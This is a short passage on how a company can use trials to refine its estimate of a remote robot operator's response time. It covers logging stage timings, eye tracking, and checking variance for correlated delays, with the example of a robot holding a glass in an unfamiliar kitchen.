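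The company can also use the trials to correct the method. The software can log when the video appears, when the controls line up and when the operator acts, and an eye tracker can show when she reads the message. If the stage times add up to more than the total, some stages overlap. If the variance of the totals is larger than the sum of the stage variances, delays tend to occur together, and the company can calculate their correlation instead of assuming it. It should first replace the assumptions with the largest deviations. For the robot holding the glass, that means measuring how long people need to understand an unfamiliar kitchen.
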